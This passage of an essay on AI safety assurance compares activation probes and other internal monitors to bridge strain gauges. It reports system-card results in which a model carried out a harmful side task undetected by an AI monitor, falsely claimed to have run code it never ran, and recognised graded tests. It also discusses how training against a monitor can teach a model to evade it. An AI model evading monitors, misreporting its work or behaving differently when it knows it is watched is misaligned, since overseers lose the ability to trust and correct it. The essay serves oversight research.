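Anthropic's checks on its 2026 models fit this approach because they combine behavioural audits, readings of internals and monitoring of use. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the company instructed the model to carry out a harmful side task without alerting an AI monitor. The model succeeded about 25% of the time when the monitor had no access to its reasoning and 16 to 17% of the time when the monitor had access. Monitoring the reasoning thus stopped about a third of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.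 The model is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning contains, so a monitor that reads activations would be most useful if it caught the attempts that left no sign in the reasoning.

Nanda's position makes it hard to size a margin. A developer cannot measure how much the layers' mistakes overlap for a kind of deception it has never caught, so nobody can say with much confidence how much the layers reduce the risk. The people who demand understanding are right that this is less assurance than engineers give for a bridge, but they have not shown that their own method can provide that assurance for a frontier model in time to be useful.

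### Internal monitors as strain gauges

Bridge engineers often glue strain gauges to steel to measure how far it has stretched. A gauge can give useful warning without any theory of atoms, but only if tests have established how far that steel can stretch before it fails. Suppose a gauge shows that a beam has stretched by 500 parts in a million. A common structural steel starts to stretch permanently at about 1,250 parts in a million, so a beam made of it would have a safety factor of 2.5 against yielding. The same gauge would give no warning of a cracking weld at the other end of the beam.

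The simplest internal monitor for an AI model is a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a score for something like deception or a dangerous subject. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are boring but work. Developers build a probe from labelled examples, so they know how often it is right on examples of that kind. This is like testing a gauge on the type of steel it will measure, but the test covers only the failures that somebody could label.

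Anthropic has used a more flexible tool that turns an activation into an English sentence. It is trained to produce sentences from which a second network can reconstruct the activation, so a plausible sentence can still be partly wrong. Researchers therefore have to check it against other evidence.

Readings of a model's internals can sometimes reveal that its claims are false. In one session described in the system card, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively "in my runs". The readings indicated that the model had never run the game, which was correct because the session had no tools for running code. Other readings are harder to use. In a long simulated conversation, the model behaved well with a user who had become dependent on it, while the readings indicated that the conversation was a graded exercise. That was also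 correct, but it does not show whether the model would have behaved worse with a real user.

To give the reading that meaning, researchers would have to change the model's awareness in many conversations and check whether its behaviour changed too. Hua and colleagues' experiment is a template for this kind of calibration because they knew how their model behaved when it was unaware. Researchers could repeat it with more serious behaviours, such as cheating on a task, and record how strong the reading was each time the model misbehaved. They would then know the level at which trouble tends to start, much like the 1,250 parts in a million.

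That level would hold only for the model they had calibrated. The readings in the system card come from an early version of Mythos 5.1, and further training can change both what a model does and how it represents its own behaviour. Unlike a bridge fitted with gauges, a model can also adapt to its monitors. If a developer keeps training a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may now represent the misbehaviour in a way the monitor misses. The developer can keep one monitor out of training altogether and compare it with the others whenever they stop raising alarms.
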